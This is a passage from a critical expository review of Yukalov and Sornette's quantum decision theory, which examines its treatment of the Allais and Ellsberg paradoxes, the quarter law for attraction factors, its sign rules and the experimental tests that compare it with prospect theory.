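This derivation puts all four lotteries into a single choice, although people in Allais's problem make two separate ones. It also led Yukalov and Sornette to an odd result about the independence axiom. They proved that, under a further condition on the attraction factors, people would still strictly prefer the combination of the sure million and the 5-million ticket to the combination of the other two. If "combination" means a coin toss, as it does in the axiom, the two combinations are the same lottery, and people would be preferring it to itself. In a later review, *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Yukalov abandons this result and holds that identical mixtures have equal probabilities of being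 chosen and that QDT has no independence axiom to violate.

For Ellsberg's urns, Yukalov and Sornette assume that both offer the same chance of winning. The utility factors are then equal and cancel, and the alternation law leaves

p(known urn) − p(unknown urn) = 2q(known urn).

Any positive attraction factor for the known urn, however small, therefore produces a majority for it.

### The predicted shares

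If utility equals the amount of money in millions, the sure million has an expected utility of 1 and the mixed gamble has 1.39, so their utility factors are 0.42 and 0.58. Adding 1/4 for the more attractive option gives the sure million a share of 67%. If it were the less attractive option, its share would be 17%.

The expected utilities of the tickets are 0.50 and 0.11, which gives the 5-million ticket a utility factor of 0.82. The predicted share of people choosing it is 57% if q is −1/4 and 82% if q is zero, as in the 2010 treatment. If q is +1/4, the sum is 1.07, which the usual procedure caps at 100%. A q of 1/4 also exceeds the limit on two-mode interference, which is 0.18 here. The majority choice is the same in all three cases, so this half of the paradox does not require an attraction factor.

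The 2023 review compares none of these figures with observed shares, but Yukalov and Sornette do so for a version by Kahneman and Tversky with smaller prizes. In the first choice, one option was a sure 2,400, and the other was a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options gives the second choice, between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. QDT predicts that 75% of people will take the sure amount in the first choice and that 75% will take the option with the larger prize in the second. The observed shares were 82% and 83%, within the error of about 10 percentage points that Yukalov and Sornette allow. The utility factor of the option with the larger prize is 0.50 in both choices, so the predicted reversal comes entirely from a change in the sign of q.

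For Ellsberg's urns, people who have no reason to expect more of one colour should value both bets equally. With f = 1/2 for each urn, the quarter law predicts that 75% will choose the known urn whichever colour wins. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* leaves the share r of red balls open and gives the known urn a probability of

p = 1/(1 + 2r) + 1/4

when red wins. This is above 1/2 for every possible r, which the review takes as the solution of the paradox. But the actual share cannot influence people who don't know it, so r has to be what they believe. On that reading, 59% of people who believed that 95 of the 100 balls were red would still prefer the 50-50 urn.

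An experiment with 666 people by Dimmock and colleagues (2015) allows a rough check of the predicted 75%. *The Ellsberg paradox* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2016) reports its results as matching probabilities, which the experimenters found by changing the contents of the known urn until a person was indifferent between it and the unknown one. With two colours, the average matching probability was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the answers followed a normal distribution, about two-thirds of people would be below 0.50 and so prefer the original known urn. That is a little under 75%, though the real distribution may have another shape.

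The same experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that people always avoid unknown odds. When only one of ten colours won, participants on average valued the unknown urn as if it offered a 22% chance of winning, more than twice the 10% that equal proportions would give. The two urns again have equal utility factors, so uncertainty aversion and the quarter law still predict a 75% probability of choosing the known urn. Most participants could still have preferred the known urn despite this average, but al-Nowaihi and Dhami list a preference for unknown odds at low probabilities among the established findings.

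### How QDT sets the sign

Depending on the sign of q, the theory predicts that either 67% or 17% of people choose the sure million, and that either 75% or 25% choose the known urn. The interference formula allows both signs and does not distinguish the two urns, since a draw from either can be red or black. Yukalov and Sornette therefore need a separate rule to determine the sign.

Yukalov and Sornette's first rule was uncertainty aversion, which they also used for the disjunction effect. *Physics of risk and uncertainty in quantum decision making* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2008) lists what makes an option more attractive: a more certain gain, a less certain loss, acting under certainty, or holding back under uncertainty. The rule gives the right sign for the sure million and the known urn. But a dislike of unknown odds was already the usual explanation of Ellsberg's result, and QDT adds only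 the figure of 75%.

Uncertainty aversion is less helpful when both options are risky. Applied strictly, it would favour a 34% chance of 2.4 thousand over a 33% chance of 2.5 thousand, and most people choose the opposite. In 2014 Yukalov and Sornette published a rule for two lotteries with similar utilities. One multiplies two ratios:

(largest gain in lottery 1 ÷ largest gain in lottery 2) × (probability of the smallest gain in lottery 2 ÷ probability of the smallest gain in lottery 1).

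Lottery 1 is more attractive if the product is above 1, and otherwise lottery 2 is. With the 33% chance of 2.5 thousand as lottery 1, the product is 1.042 × 0.985, or 1.03, so the lottery with the larger prize is correctly classed as more attractive.

Sure gains are a problem for the formula. The smallest gain in a sure 2.4 thousand is 2.4 thousand itself, with a probability of 1. If lottery 1 is the risky alternative, with its 1% chance of nothing, the product is about 104, and the formula as printed favours the gamble that most people reject. In their worked example, Yukalov and Sornette instead set the ratio of probabilities to zero, which amounts to treating "nothing" as the smallest gain of the sure option, with a probability of zero.

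*Quantum Decision Theory in Simple Risky Choices* (Favre, Wittwer and colleagues, 2016) adds this exception to the rule, but only for a sure gain listed second. If the sure 2.4 thousand comes first, the product is 0.96 × 0.01, and the sure gain gets the negative sign. The rule therefore treats whichever option comes first as unattractive whenever a sure gain is compared with a risky lottery that has a larger top prize. Order does not matter in the 2014 original, where the printed formula favours the gamble and the convention in the worked examples favours the sure gain. The slip in the 2016 rule does not affect that paper's analysis, which always puts the risky lottery first.

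In 2018 Yukalov and Sornette replaced the rule. *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* acknowledges that the older criterion did not always give a unique answer, and introduces a score for each lottery:

a = Σ x · 10^p(x).

The lottery with the higher score is the more attractive. Probabilities enter as exponents because neuroscience experiments suggest that people attend to them more than to payoffs, and the paper justifies the base of 10 by the decimal number system. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the first choice, the sure amount scores 24 and the gamble 16.3, so the rule ranks them correctly. But in Allais's own version, the sure million scores 10 and the mixed gamble 14.1, so the 2018 rule classes the sure million as unattractive and predicts that only 17% will take it.

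*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* changes the base to 30, and the scores become 30 for the sure million and 27.7 for the mixed gamble. To obtain 30, Yukalov compares a lottery with probability p of winning to one with a tenth of that probability and ten times the prize. He assumes that the two are equally attractive when p is 3/4, the midpoint of the range from 1/2 to 1. The model predicts Allais's first choice correctly only if the base is above about 23.4, which requires p to be below 0.81, so assuming a slightly higher p for a typical "fairly certain" lottery would have reversed the prediction.

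A small improvement to an option can also lower its score. Suppose the sure million paid one extra dollar on 11 of the 100 equally likely draws. The formula would then treat 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 as separate payoffs, and the score would fall from 30 to about 22, making the option the unattractive one.

### A quantum account without a sign rule

Interference can also act on the probability of winning itself, which removes the need to decide separately which urn is attractive. In the model by al-Nowaihi and Dhami, a person imagines filling the unknown urn with two balls drawn from the known one, each replaced after its draw. If a ball from the known urn wins with probability p, the unknown urn holds two winning balls with probability p² and one with probability 2p(1 − p). In ordinary probability, the chance of then drawing a winning ball is

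p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p,

so there is no reason to prefer either urn. Quantum probability gives a different answer because the event "X and (Y or Z)" need not equal "(X and Y) or (X and Z)". The table compares the model's predictions with the data of Dimmock and colleagues.

| Chance in the known urn | Average matching probability | Predicted by the model | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
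| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.171 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.417 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.695 | 0.4 |

With no fitted parameters, the model reproduces the switch from seeking unknown odds to avoiding them. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami also conclude that the prediction of 0.171 is statistically compatible with the observed 0.22, but they divide the gap by the standard deviation of individual answers, 0.25. The standard error of an average over 666 people is about 0.01, so the data are inconsistent with this prediction, though consistent with the other two. The model also assumes two draws, partly to keep the mathematics simple, and nobody had run an experiment with an urn filled in this way.

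Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's objections to other quantum models concern flexibility. Jerome Busemeyer and Peter Bruza explain Ellsberg's result with a parameter whose sign determines whether a person avoids or seeks unknown odds. One value cannot produce both attitudes in the same person, and this objection applies equally to using uncertainty aversion as QDT's sign rule. Diederik Aerts and colleagues choose the assumed proportion of the unknown colours to fit people's choices. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami reply that ordinary theories can also explain the paradox if the unknown colours need not have equal probabilities. They make a similar complaint about Andrei Khrennikov and Emmanuel Haven's very general framework, in which the paradox returns if one assumes equal probabilities.

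Some findings are difficult for all these accounts to explain. For example, people no longer prefer the known urn when they are assured that their choice is anonymous, which suggests that the preference comes from a fear of looking foolish. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami say that their model does not address this. In QDT, one could describe it as an effect of context on q, but none of the sign rules would have predicted it.

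### Prospect theory and models of ambiguity

Busemeyer and Bruza themselves concluded that the two paradoxes "do not point to any unique advantage for the quantum model", because theories with distorted probabilities can accommodate them too. The best known is cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the standard descriptive model of risky choice. It replaces money by a value function v and probabilities by weights from a function w, which exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. The formulas that Favre and colleagues reproduce are, for gains, v(x) = x^α and

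w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If 1 million has a value of 1, then under expected utility, choosing the sure million implies that 5 million is worth less than 1.1, and choosing the 5-million ticket implies that it is worth more than 1.1. In CPT, with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of γ = 0.61, the upper limit rises to 1.47 and the lower limit falls to 1.05, so any value between them allows both common choices. This range exists because the last 1% that turns a 99% chance into certainty carries a weight of about 9%. However, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of α, 0.88, makes 5 million worth 4.1, so CPT with their published parameters predicts that people will choose the mixed gamble over the sure million. To fit Allais's choices, α must be below about 0.24.

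Yukalov and Sornette object that prospect theory measures gains and losses from a reference point that differs between people and that nobody can observe. They add that a reference point suits gambles with several steps, while most paradoxes involve only one. The objection does not apply to prospect theory's explanation of Allais's choices, which depends on how people weight probabilities and works with a reference point fixed at zero.

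Ellsberg's paradox requires a further explanation, because the unknown urn has no stated probabilities to distort. The usual remedy, according to *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (2016), is to represent beliefs by capacities, which resemble probabilities but need not add up to 1. Someone might give red and black a capacity of 0.4 each, although one of them is certain to come up. Both bets on the unknown urn are then worth less than a 50% chance. *A Quantum Model for the Ellsberg and Machina Paradoxes* (2012) describes this approach, Choquet expected utility, alongside several others. In max-min expected utility, a person considers a range of possible proportions and judges each bet by the worst of them. If the range runs from 40% to 60% red, both bets are again worth a 40% chance. In the smooth model, a person calculates the expected utility for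 each possible proportion, applies a concave function to it and averages the results, so a wider spread of proportions lowers the bet's value.

These models can match the average of 0.40 exactly, but only because the modeller is free to choose the capacity, the range or the curve. The quarter law gives the modeller less freedom to set the size of the effect. However, it predicts the share of people who choose each urn, whereas a matching probability measures how much chance of winning people would give up to avoid the unknown urn.

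## Lottery experiments and whether the theory can be refuted

QDT is testable mainly because it limits the size of q. If one fits q to each result, no experiment can contradict the formula p = f + q or the alternation law, so Yukalov and Sornette fix q in advance. *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* lists the absence of fitted parameters among the differences between QDT and other quantum models of choice. Experiments can contradict the quarter law, the sign rules and, in the Hilbert-space version, the requirement that q stay below the smaller utility factor.

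### Twenty-seven people and 5,400 choices

Favre and colleagues tested the quarter law on 27 people who made 200 choices each. Every choice was between a chance of winning 50 Swiss francs and a smaller sure amount. The chance of winning ranged from 5% to 90% and the sure amount from 0 to 49 francs, and each person received the outcome of one randomly selected choice. If the gamble pays with probability w and the sure amount is x, its utility factor is

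f = 50w/(50w + x).

Few exact pairs came up often enough to give a reliable share of people taking the gamble, so Favre and colleagues pooled all choices with the same f to two decimal places. They left out any pool in which everybody or nobody took the gamble, because f + q may have risen above 1 or fallen below 0, which would hide the true size of q.

The average size of q was 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.01. When they first averaged within each person, it was 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the same standard error. They count both figures as agreeing with 1/4 because the gap is within one or two standard deviations. But a standard deviation describes how much q varies between choices or people. The precision of an average depends on its standard error, and these averages are eight and four standard errors below 1/4. Their criterion would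 also count the first average as agreeing with no interference at all, since two standard deviations around 0.17 run from −0.03 to 0.37, a range that includes zero.

Favre and colleagues concede that 0.25 lies outside the standard error of their result. They attribute the gap to a biased sample, since the quarter law assumes no knowledge about the participants, and theirs were mostly young adults of similar background. They suggest that the law would hold more exactly in a sample containing every type of decision strategy, but leave identifying the types to later research. Without a list of types and their proportions, one can blame the sample for any deviation from 0.25.

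The theory did better where the two options had equal utility factors. The gamble received 21% of choices, against a predicted 25%, which puts its q at −0.29. But this is the case where 1/4 is a sensible guess even without quantum theory, and ordinary risk aversion also makes q negative.

The 2018 sign rule, which came after Favre and colleagues' paper, also fits these data reasonably well. For winning chances between 20% and 90%, its formula makes the gamble more attractive once f passes a threshold between 0.53 and 0.62. The men in the study switched from the sure amount to the gamble at f between 0.50 and 0.55, and the women at f between 0.55 and 0.66. However, a fixed q of 1/4 implies that the share choosing the gamble jumps from about 35% to about 85% at the threshold, whereas the observed share rose gradually.

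The theory's predictions fitted individual choices poorly. Of the four people whose results Favre and colleagues show, one seems to have worked out the expected values and chosen the larger, one kept choosing the sure amount until the gamble was far better, and one made many apparently random choices. The quarter law might describe the fourth person. QDT treats a single person's q as random, so the poor fit doesn't refute the theory, but it is unclear what an average over such different people measures.

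### Other ways to reach 1/4

Suppose an experimenter spreads the utility factor f of the first option evenly between 0 and 1. People who always take the option with the higher expected value never choose the first option when f is below 1/2 and always choose it when f is above 1/2. Their attraction factor q is −f in the first case and 1 − f in the second. Its average size is exactly 1/4, even though these people have no emotions or biases for it to represent.

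People who toss a coin for every choice satisfy the law too. They take the first option half the time, so the size of q is |1/2 − f|, which also averages 1/4. If people aim for the higher expected value but choose the other option by mistake with probability e,

average |q| = 1/4 − e + 2e².

An error rate of 10% gives 0.17 and one of 5% gives 0.205, close to the two averages that Favre and colleagues found. Excluding unanimous choices, as they did, would remove the perfect maximisers from the data but keep nearly all the coin-tossers and, in a large enough group, most of the error-prone maximisers. The participants were more cautious than either, since 79% of their choices went to the sure amount when the utility factors were equal. Still, an experimenter can't tell from an average near 1/4 whether interference, arithmetic or a coin produced the choices, and the sign of q in each problem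 is more informative.

### The predictions for gains and losses

*Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* tests the sign and the size together. Yukalov and Sornette took 14 problems that Kahneman and Tversky had given to groups of about 100 people, seven with gains and seven with losses. They replaced the fixed 1/4 by

average |q| = (1 + ν)/6,

where ν is the share of problems in which the two utility factors are nearly equal. The formula gives values from 1/6 to 1/3, with 1/4 in the middle. Nine of the 14 problems counted as nearly equal, so the predicted size was 0.274. The observed average was 0.275.

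That match depends a good deal on two questionable steps. "Nearly equal" means that 2|f1 − f2| is below 1%, and the paper derives this threshold by requiring a number that stays the same when raised to any power. The number 1 has this property, but it corresponds to 1% only because the paper measures the difference in per cent. If the difference is measured as a fraction, the same argument gives a threshold of 100%, so all 14 problems count as nearly equal and the prediction becomes 0.333.

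The second step omits the same factor of 2 as the earlier derivations of the quarter law. With the factor restored, the average size of q is (1 + ν)/3, or 0.55, which is larger than any attraction factor possible in these problems.

The predictions for single problems were still fairly good. The sign rule identified the majority choice in all 14, and the predicted shares were off by 9 percentage points on average. The largest error was for a choice between a 20% chance of losing 4,000 and a 25% chance of losing 3,000, where 42% took the first option and the theory predicted 21%. The revised size adds little, because using a plain 1/4 instead changes the average error by less than half a percentage point.

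Kahneman and Tversky chose these problems to show where expected utility theory fails, and the utility factors all lie between 0.48 and 0.52. The size of q is therefore close to the distance between the majority's share and 50%. An average of 0.275 means the typical majority was about 77%, in problems meant to demonstrate a clear preference. Problems with weaker majorities would have given a smaller average.

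Fourteen correct signs are harder to dismiss, since guessing would get them all right only once in 16,384 attempts. But Yukalov and Sornette introduced the rule in the same paper, decades after the results were known. All 14 signs remain correct with the later base of 30 instead of 10. Such adjustments are limited, because Allais's problem requires a base above about 23, and Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400 requires one below about 59.

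That last problem also shows that the score has little to do with how strongly people prefer an option. With a base of 10, the formula gives the two options scores of 5.34 and 5.25 (the paper misprints the first as 16.57), yet 83% of people chose the higher-scoring option.

In 2026 Yukalov and Yukalova reported two more averages. The average size of q was 0.27 for 18 lotteries from Kahneman and Tversky and 0.22 for a newer set of 67 problems, which participants answered twice, about two weeks apart. The newer set contained 27 problems with gains, 19 with losses and 21 with both, and the average was 0.22 in each class. Yukalov and Yukalova describe both results as perfect agreement with the quarter law.

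The second result is the better test because it covers many more problems. Its average of 0.22 may be closer to the theory's prediction than it looks, because if utility factors are evenly spread and every q is 1/4 in size, cutting off the probabilities at 0 and 1 lowers the measured average to 7/32, or about 0.22. But people who maximise expected value and make mistakes in 3% of their choices would also produce 0.22. Yukalov and Yukalova give only the average for this larger set. They don't report how often the sign rule correctly predicted the majority's choice, which would have been the more demanding test.

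### Fitting the attraction factor

Yukalov and Sornette have also helped fit q to data, as researchers do with the parameters of other theories of choice. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023) used 91 pairs of lotteries with payoffs between −100 and 100. The 142 participants chose one lottery from each pair in two sessions about two weeks apart, so the researchers could fit each model to the first session and use it to predict the second.

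They began with the changes of mind between sessions. Individuals reversed about 29% of their choices, although the majority's choice changed in only four of the 91 pairs. If everyone takes option A with the same probability p and chooses afresh each time, the probability of a reversal is

2p(1 − p).

This formula has no adjustable parameters and captures the general pattern, but it predicts too many reversals. The fit improves if the population is assumed to contain two groups in a ratio of about 3 to 1. The larger group follows the majority more strongly than average, and the smaller one is nearly indifferent or opposes it.

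Kovalenko and colleagues regard this as support for QDT's premise that choice is inherently probabilistic. But it supports any model in which people choose with stable probabilities, since neither formula contains an attraction factor. They also point out a link to the quarter law. When the two groups are equal in size and the average share is near 1/2, the best fit puts one group 0.25 above that share and the other 0.25 below it. Their own estimate of the group sizes, however, is 73% and 27%, which makes the deviations 0.15 and 0.40.

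For the main comparison, they used a probabilistic version of CPT as the utility factor:

f(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ(V(A) − V(B)))),

where V is an option's value in CPT and φ determines how sharply people respond to differences in value. This model has five parameters. The QDT version adds

q(A) = min(f(A), f(B)) × tanh(a(U(A) − U(B))).

Here U is a second expected utility, calculated with a function that falls steeply when a loss would take most of a person's initial 100 units. The function tanh keeps the second factor between −1 and 1. The extra term adds two parameters, a for its strength and η for the curvature of U, so the group-level model has seven parameters with the term and five without it. A likelihood-ratio test, which allows for the extra parameters, favoured the larger model at the 95% level.

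The table gives the squared errors in the predicted shares for the second session, added up over the pairs.

| Type of lottery pair | CPT alone | CPT with an attraction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gains and losses | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Gains only | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| All 91 pairs | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The total corresponds to a typical error of about 9 percentage points per pair without the attraction factor and 8 with it. Three-quarters of the improvement comes from the pairs with losses only. When fitting the models to individuals, Kovalenko and colleagues kept a and η at their group values, which left five parameters per person in both models. The share of correctly predicted choices rose from 73% to 74%, or about one more choice per person. The QDT version gave a higher probability to the actual answers of two-thirds of the participants. Fitting the majority followers and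 the contrarians separately made the predictions worse, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting.

They argue that no model could have gained much more. If a person chooses the preferred option with 75% probability, even a perfect model will be wrong a quarter of the time. They calculated from the fitted probabilities that a perfect model would average about 75% correct predictions, just above the 74% that QDT achieved. This limit is a good reason not to dismiss the improvement for being small, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement.

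The fitted attraction factor, q, adds a strong aversion to large losses. It contains no modes, amplitudes or angles, and a classical economist could add the same term to CPT without mentioning interference. CPT measures loss aversion by a parameter λ, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. Adding q to the model reduced λ from 1.11 to 1.02, so q was capturing some of the loss aversion previously captured by λ. Crediting interference with the improvement would require comparing q with other two-parameter additions to CPT, or an experiment in which the extra term disappears when the uncertainty behind the modes does. Kovalenko and colleagues acknowledge that they tested two assumptions jointly, the CPT form of f and the loss-averse form of q, and they call for tests of other combinations.

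Their result also poses a problem for the quarter law. The fitted q is small for most pairs and becomes large only when big losses are possible. In the tests with an average near 1/4, f came from expected values alone, so q had to account for everything that expected value leaves out, including ordinary risk aversion. When f comes from CPT, which leaves out less, q is smaller. QDT allows f to come from any measure of an option's value, so a universal average of 1/4 can't hold for all the permitted choices of f. Yukalov and Sornette can reply that 1/4 is only a starting estimate for someone without further information, and that fitted data supply such information. In that case, a different average in a well-studied population would not count against the law.

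The factor min(f(A), f(B)) in the fitted formula is the limit that two-mode interference imposes. Kovalenko and colleagues present it as a new constraint, tighter than the old range from −1 to 1. Unlike the quarter law, it applies to every choice, so one reliable exception would refute it. The prisoner's dilemma data, as interpreted in QDT, are such an exception, yet Yukalov and Sornette count them among the theory's successes.

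Ferro, Kovalenko and Sornette (2021), in *Estimation and Comparison Between Rank-Dependent Expected Utility, Cumulative Prospect Theory*, built a second version of QDT on rank-dependent utility, which also distorts probabilities, according to an outcome's rank among the possible outcomes, but treats gains and losses alike. When they fitted all participants together, adding an attraction factor improved both classical theories, and CPT with an attraction factor did best. When they fitted people individually, the rank-dependent models, with or without q, described more people than the CPT models did. A model that includes another as a special case can always fit the same data at least as well, so the group result supports the attraction factor only to the extent that the improvement in fit outweighs the added flexibility. The reversal between group and individual fits is a further reason for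 caution, because if the best form of f depends on whether one models a group or a person, so does whatever remains for q to explain.

### Quantum critics and a classical theory

The best-known refutation of quantum models of judgement concerns a different family. Those models explain why answers to two survey questions can depend on their order. In the simplest of them, each answer corresponds to a single direction in the vector space. The probability of answering yes to B after yes to A is then |⟨b|a⟩|², where a and b are the directions for the two answers. Reversing the order of the questions leaves this number unchanged, so

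P(yes to B after yes to A) = P(yes to A after yes to B).

Thomas Boyer-Kassem, Sébastien Duchêne and Eric Guerci derived a set of equations from this symmetry in 2016 and found that most of the existing data they examined violated them. The test does not apply to models that represent an answer with more than one dimension. It also does not apply to QDT's applications to lotteries, because these predict a single choice and there is no second answer to compare it with.

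Critics also argue that anything only quantum theory can describe must be a quantum object, whereas the brain is a classical one. Yukalov and Sornette had answered that they borrow only the mathematics. In *Emotions as intrinsic colored noise in biological systems*, Yukalov and Yukalova (2026) side with the critics. They call the quantum description too complicated, with too many undefined notions and parameters, and they treat emotion as noise added to rational choice. The noise is "coloured", meaning that it favours some values of q over others. In *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks* they add that fitting quantum parameters to an experiment in order to explain the same experiment is "senseless". The quarter law also holds in their classical theory, so any lottery result that supports the law supports the classical version equally well.

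The classical version also makes a claim that does not depend on the average size of q. Groups of people exchange information about their choices, and the attraction factor of each group shrinks as

q(t) = q(0) e^(−M(t)),

where M(t) measures the information that the group has gained by time t from others whose choice probabilities differ from its own. Two groups that already choose alike learn nothing from each other, so their attraction factors stay as they were. Talking to people who choose differently should therefore weaken a bias, and talking to people who share it should not.

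An experimenter could test this by letting people discuss the Allais or Ellsberg choices in mixed and in like-minded groups, but the two 2026 papers illustrate it with simulations. The simulated choices can settle down, oscillate forever or vary chaotically, depending heavily on how long people remember and how much they imitate each other. In one run without imitation, two groups with utility factors of 0.3 and 0.1 both end at a probability of 0.4, so the bias remains after the discussion. In a real test, experimenters would have to measure memory and imitation separately before using them to predict the result.
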